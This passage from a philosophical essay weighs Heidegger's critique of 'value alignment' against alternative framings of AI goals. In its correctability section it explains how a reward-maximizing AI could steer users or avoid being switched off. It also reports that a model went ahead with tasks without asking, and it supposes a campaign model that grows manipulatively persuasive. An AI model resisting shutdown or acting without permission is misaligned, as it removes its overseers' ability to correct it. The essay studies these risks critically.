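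But the phrase doesn't guarantee this reading. A system fitted to the preferences of people who are indifferent to whales would be indifferent too, and its developers could still call it aligned with human values. The complaint therefore gives good support to the conclusion that the word misleads, and a little to the idea that the framing hides options, since people who ask only whose values to use may not ask what else has a claim on them.

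It doesn't follow that people should stop treating human beings as special. Wearing describes the worry that anyone who rejects humanism must also reject the essential worth of human beings, and Heidegger's writings do little to remove that worry. The residents of the care home are better served by a phrase that overstates the place of human beings than by a philosophy that can't explain why each of them matters.

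### Whether the project is nihilistic

The strongest conclusion of the argument is that alignment research is nihilistic. If nihilism is the forgetting of being, as Heidegger defines it, then alignment research is nihilistic, but so are dentistry and railway scheduling, and nothing follows about alignment in particular. If nihilism has its ordinary meaning, the belief that nothing matters, the conclusion is plainly false of researchers who worry about what machines might do to people. Neither Shakeri nor Thomson says that anyone should abandon AI. Shakeri wants people to use it as an instrument, and Thomson looks for promise as well as danger in technology.

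A more interesting version starts from David Plunkett's *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"* (2024), which takes Heidegger's central idea to be that modern technology discloses the world in a way that prevents people from encountering their own essence and living in the light of it. Applying this to alignment is again an inference, but the danger would be that people come to see themselves as holders of values for systems to match. Shakeri similarly fears that people may treat their own anxieties and mortality as "mere parameters".

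This is a prediction about people, so it could come true in one place and not in another. In the care home it would have come true if, after some years with the system, the nurses read out a score when a daughter asked how her mother was, and didn't feel they had left anything out. Shakeri presents it as a danger, not as something he has observed. Among researchers the signs are mixed. Some have begun to replace human raters with models, while others have objected in print that preferences are a poor substitute for what people care about. Several of these critics, including Smart, work at Google.

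## Other descriptions of the goal, and whether they avoid the objection

If the phrase "value alignment" misleads people, researchers could describe their goal differently, and several have tried. Some keep the word "values" but change what it means. Others want systems to follow norms, respect people's claims on one another, do what the user intends, or stay open to correction, and a few Heideggerians recommend "letting be."

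Heidegger's objection has three parts, and a proposal can escape one without escaping the others. So it is worth asking of each proposal:

- whether things still matter only because someone has decided that they do (Heidegger says that the will "posits" values);
- whether what people care about becomes an object for someone to inspect, compare or score;
- whether the purpose is to keep people in control.

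Heidegger never considered these proposals, apart from letting be, so the answers are inferences from his texts. A proposal that is open to his objection is not always faulty, since people can have good reasons for making a rule or wanting to stop a machine.

### Values that no single scale can rank

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that two things can be unequal even when neither is better. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she imagines someone who compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea and finds neither tastier. If they were equal, any small improvement to the tea would make it the better drink. But he may prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the first one and still not think it better than the coffee. Chang says the coffee and the tea are "on a par".

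A reward model can't represent this. Suppose a daughter is deciding whether her father should live with her or in a care home, and she thinks neither is better. The model has to give both options the same score, say 3.0. The home then improves its night staffing a little, which raises its score to 3.1. By the standard formula, the model now predicts she would choose the home about 52 times in 100. That prediction fits someone who is torn, but a system that maximizes the score will recommend the home every time.

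Using two scores solves the technical problem. If living with her scores 2 for safety and 5 for closeness, and the home scores 5 and 2, raising the home's safety to 5.1 makes it better than it was without making it better than living with her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues list such representations among the alternatives to a single reward in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They also draw on Chang to describe a good assistant, which would help the daughter understand both options and leave the choice to her, without pretending to know which is better.

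In a column on AI, Chang also calls value alignment "arguably the most important, if vexing, problem faced by AI developers today". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, quotes the column and objects that deep learning systems weigh many possibilities, not just two as she suggests. This doesn't affect her point about parity, since a system can weigh a hundred possibilities and still rank them all in one order. His stronger objection is that AI systems learn people's actual values from the examples people set, not an idealized version of them. If most people choose care homes by price, a system will learn that, whatever the correct theory of value is.

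Giving up the single scale removes what Heidegger found degrading in calling God the highest value. But the daughter still compares her options, and scoring them on two scales turns them into objects as much as scoring them on one does. Chang also thinks that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a reason to choose one by committing to it. A Heideggerian would call this positing. The positing seems fairly harmless here, because the daughter's father mattered to her before she committed to anything. Control plays no part in Chang's theory.

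### Values as what people pay attention to

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman also keep the word. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they complain about an earlier project that asked the public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The results included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", and nobody could tell from the votes what the voters cared about. Their own method works like this:

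1. A chatbot shows a participant a specific request, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. It then asks what the participant paid attention to in meaningful choices of their own.
2. It sets aside whatever was merely a means. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend needs it to be open and intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second tells us what she cares about.
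3. It writes the rest on a "values card", as a short list of things to attend to.
4. Participants compare two cards and say which is wiser for that situation. A card is wiser if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other.

The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph". They tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent of the participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often came out on top, although nobody had labelled them as experts. Participants liked the process, but the study doesn't show that a model trained on the graph would give better advice, because the researchers left the training for later work.

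The abortion request shows how this differs from matching preferences. If raters choose the reply they prefer, people on opposite sides of the debate will choose opposite replies. But a single reply could satisfy two of the cards, one from a person who wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and one from a person who wanted to help her find people in her life with more experience.

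The participants do not posit values in Heidegger's sense. They describe what they attended to and try to judge what is wiser, much as Heidegger did when he ranked Hölderlin above Goethe. Control isn't the main aim either, since the researchers argue that following an operator's intentions is not enough. But they define the target of alignment as "a data structure that can be turned into an objective function", which is a plain case of what Heidegger meant by objectification. A card directs a reader's attention to the girl and her situation, but a system that maximizes its agreement with the card tracks the card instead.

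In 2025 all three, with others, called for "thick models of value", which would distinguish people's lasting concerns from their passing preferences. Such models would describe people more faithfully, but they would still be models for a system to use.

### Norms and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their roles instead of with preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would behave as a good assistant should. They think the people a system affects should negotiate these standards. They add that developers already do something like this without saying so. For example, a rater who judges whether a reply is truthful is applying a standard of truthfulness, and does not have to say which reply she would enjoy.

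In their example, most people say they would like a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, so a system that matched these preferences would copy the stories. Under the alternative, writers could have a veto, because respecting people includes taking seriously their claims to their own work.

Heidegger would probably have favored a goal based on roles over one based on preferences, since he thought people act from where they already belong. Drivers and nurses have long-established practices to draw on. The role of a general-purpose AI assistant has hardly any history, so companies largely invent it and simply posit its standards. If the standards were negotiated, more people would take part, but the standards would still be posited. Heidegger would have dismissed a negotiated standard as a fabrication, but writers and readers who have both accepted one have a reason to keep to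 it.

Stating a principle also doesn't settle what it requires. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that annotators rank the same principles differently, and argues that annotators, algorithms and developers each form their own interpretation, "essentially designing their 'legal system'". Courts have ways of managing this kind of discretion that alignment so far lacks. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, starts from the law, and notes that earlier writers treated it as an umpire that calls foul on a system from above. Legislatures posit laws too, but voters can replace a legislature, while only the company can replace its annotators.

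Norms are less prone to objectification than scores. The norm "Don't copy a writer's story without permission" limits how a system may treat her without measuring how much she matters. Some of that advantage disappears if developers teach the norm by training a system on scores. The proposal is a means of preventing conflict and catastrophe, but it works through terms that the parties accept, which is hard to describe as mastery.

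### The claims people have on one another

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object to two popular goals, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They say that neither gives a system enough guidance or takes seriously the need to justify its actions to the people it affects. They propose that developers align systems with principles that come out of fair processes.

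Suppose a landlord wants his tenants to leave and asks an assistant to write to them. He would prefer a letter that exaggerates his right to evict them. A system that matched his preferences would write it, and a system trained on a wider group's preferences might too, if few of the raters had ever rented a flat. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, the system's conduct has to be justifiable to the tenants as well as to him, so it should help him write a firm letter that doesn't mislead them.

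This proposal comes closest to avoiding the objection. The tenants' claim not to be deceived doesn't depend on the landlord's valuing them, and a fair process has to take it into account because they are already there with something at stake. Someone who faces a claim has to answer it, which is different from assessing an object. The proposal also supplies what was missing from Heidegger's account of how to treat a neighbour at the door. But the principles are still posited, and the proposal doesn't directly cover forests or works of art, which cannot make claims for themselves and need somebody to make them on their behalf.

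People also need some way to agree on a process, and Google DeepMind (2020) suggests two. Developers could start from human rights, which have wide international support and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Or they could use the "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device of asking which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Heidegger distrusted both rights and reasoning of this kind, but the landlord's tenants would have good reason to welcome either.

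### Doing what the user intends

Other researchers avoid naming human ends. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how alignment became an ethical idea, quotes OpenAI researchers who in 2022 gave the objective as "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Suppose a student asks a system to mark the mistakes in his essay. He would enjoy praise more, and might well choose it if he saw both replies, but a system that followed his intention would mark the mistakes.

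This goal fits Heidegger's description of value-thinking better than the others do, though it seems modest. Whatever the user wants counts because he wants it, and everything else, including other people, enters only as a means or an obstacle. The words "helpfully and safely" bring back judgments about what is good for the user and for others, without specifying whose judgments. The goal also has a practical problem at least as serious as the philosophical one. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine a model that helps a political campaign win votes, just as the campaign intends, and under pressure from rivals becomes so persuasive that public debate suffers. Shakeri's proposal to calibrate an instrument to the person responsible for it has the same weakness.

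### Staying open to correction

A developer can also aim for a system that lets people stop or change it, whatever else it does. Suppose an assistant is reorganizing a family's photographs and the mother tells it to stop. A system that maximized her satisfaction would have a reason to carry on if it predicted that she would be grateful for the finished album, but a correctable system would stop anyway.

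Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why rewards make this difficult. Suppose a system gets a reward R for how well it handles each request, and what it maximizes is the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and c is what the user has asked for. If easy questions earn 1 each and hard ones 0.6, ten easy questions earn 10, while five of each earn 8. The system could therefore raise its total by steering the user towards easy questions. Being switched off is the extreme case, since it brings no further reward. The suggested remedy, which builds on work by Elliott Thornley, is to give the system preferences only between courses of events in which the user makes the same requests at the same times. It would then try to answer each question well but have no preference about which question came next, or about whether anyone switched it off.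 The researchers admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale. The problem is a practical one, since models such as GPT-6.1 Astra have gone ahead with tasks without asking.

Correctability posits very little, because it doesn't say what matters or turn what people care about into an object. I think it fares better against the objection than a Heideggerian might expect, given that its whole purpose is control. People who can stop a machine can find out that they were wrong to use it and then leave something alone. Heidegger offers no comparable way to discover that one has misjudged what is fitting. But somebody has to have the authority to make corrections. If the mother says stop and the father says continue, openness to correction doesn't determine which of them the machine should follow.

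### Releasement

Heidegger's own advice about technology, given in a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch, was that people can use technical devices and still keep free of them, saying yes and no to them at the same time. He called this attitude "releasement toward things" (*Gelassenheit*), which is another name for letting be.

Heideggerians who write about AI have turned the idea of letting be into questions that an organization can ask before it adopts a system. The questions are how the system presents the people it deals with, whether it treats them mainly as stock to manage, and whether letting them be would mean accepting, changing or refusing the system. A diagnostic tool that supports a doctor's own judgment would probably be acceptable. A system that ranks job applicants by predicted productivity would at least need changes, such as having a person read the applications and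 be able to depart from the ranking. If the employer liked the ranking, a developer who aimed only to match the employer's preferences would have no reason to make those changes.

Someone who practices releasement, Heidegger's own answer, posits nothing, treats nothing as an object, and gives up the wish for mastery. Companies can also act on it by pausing before they release a system, appointing a review board, and sometimes deciding not to automate a decision.

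Releasement helps much less with building a system that developers have decided to release. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, the chatbot has to reply. Letting her be could mean declining to answer, asking her questions or telling her frankly that he sounds dangerous. Two review boards that both practised releasement could also disagree about the same job applicants, and the idea would not show which board was wrong. A board that decides well will probably rely on ordinary reasons, for example that past hiring was unfair to women or that applicants deserve a hearing. These are claims that people have on the employer, which Gabriel and Keeling's proposal handles directly.

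### The case for keeping "values"

The older word, "values", has a political advantage over the alternatives. When a company says that its model follows human values, anyone can ask whose values it means. Downes asks what the values even are, and says there is no clear answer. Fewer people would think to ask whose idea of a "good assistant" a model follows, although someone in the company has decided what a good assistant refuses to do.

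MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarizes an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that depends on being able to ask this. They argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, neither crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, nor training on a written constitution justifies a controversial output or makes it politically legitimate. That complaint would be harder to make if everyone had agreed to call the output "following instructions", because the description hides that the output takes a side.

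A Heideggerian could answer that asking whose values an AI follows already treats values as possessions. The wording does, but the person asking usually wants to know who made the decision and whether she can contest it. Daniel Bashir points out that the question might not arise in the same way for people who understand technology as harmonizing the moral order with the order of the cosmos. Heidegger might have found that understanding attractive. But if nobody asked whose values a chatbot followed in a country whose citizens disagree about abortion, it would most likely be because most people had no say.

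Schmitt thought that talk of values leads to war. The trial with 500 Americans is slight evidence against him, since most participants accepted the result as fair even when it favored other people's values over their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that anyone who wants AI systems to follow standards "we" would endorse should make sure "that a 'we' exists to endorse them". People are more likely to form a "we" if they can argue about a word they all use. For example, a resident's daughter can ask whoever sold the care home its AI system whose values the system follows. If the answer is a few dozen contractors and the company's researchers, she at least knows whom to argue with.
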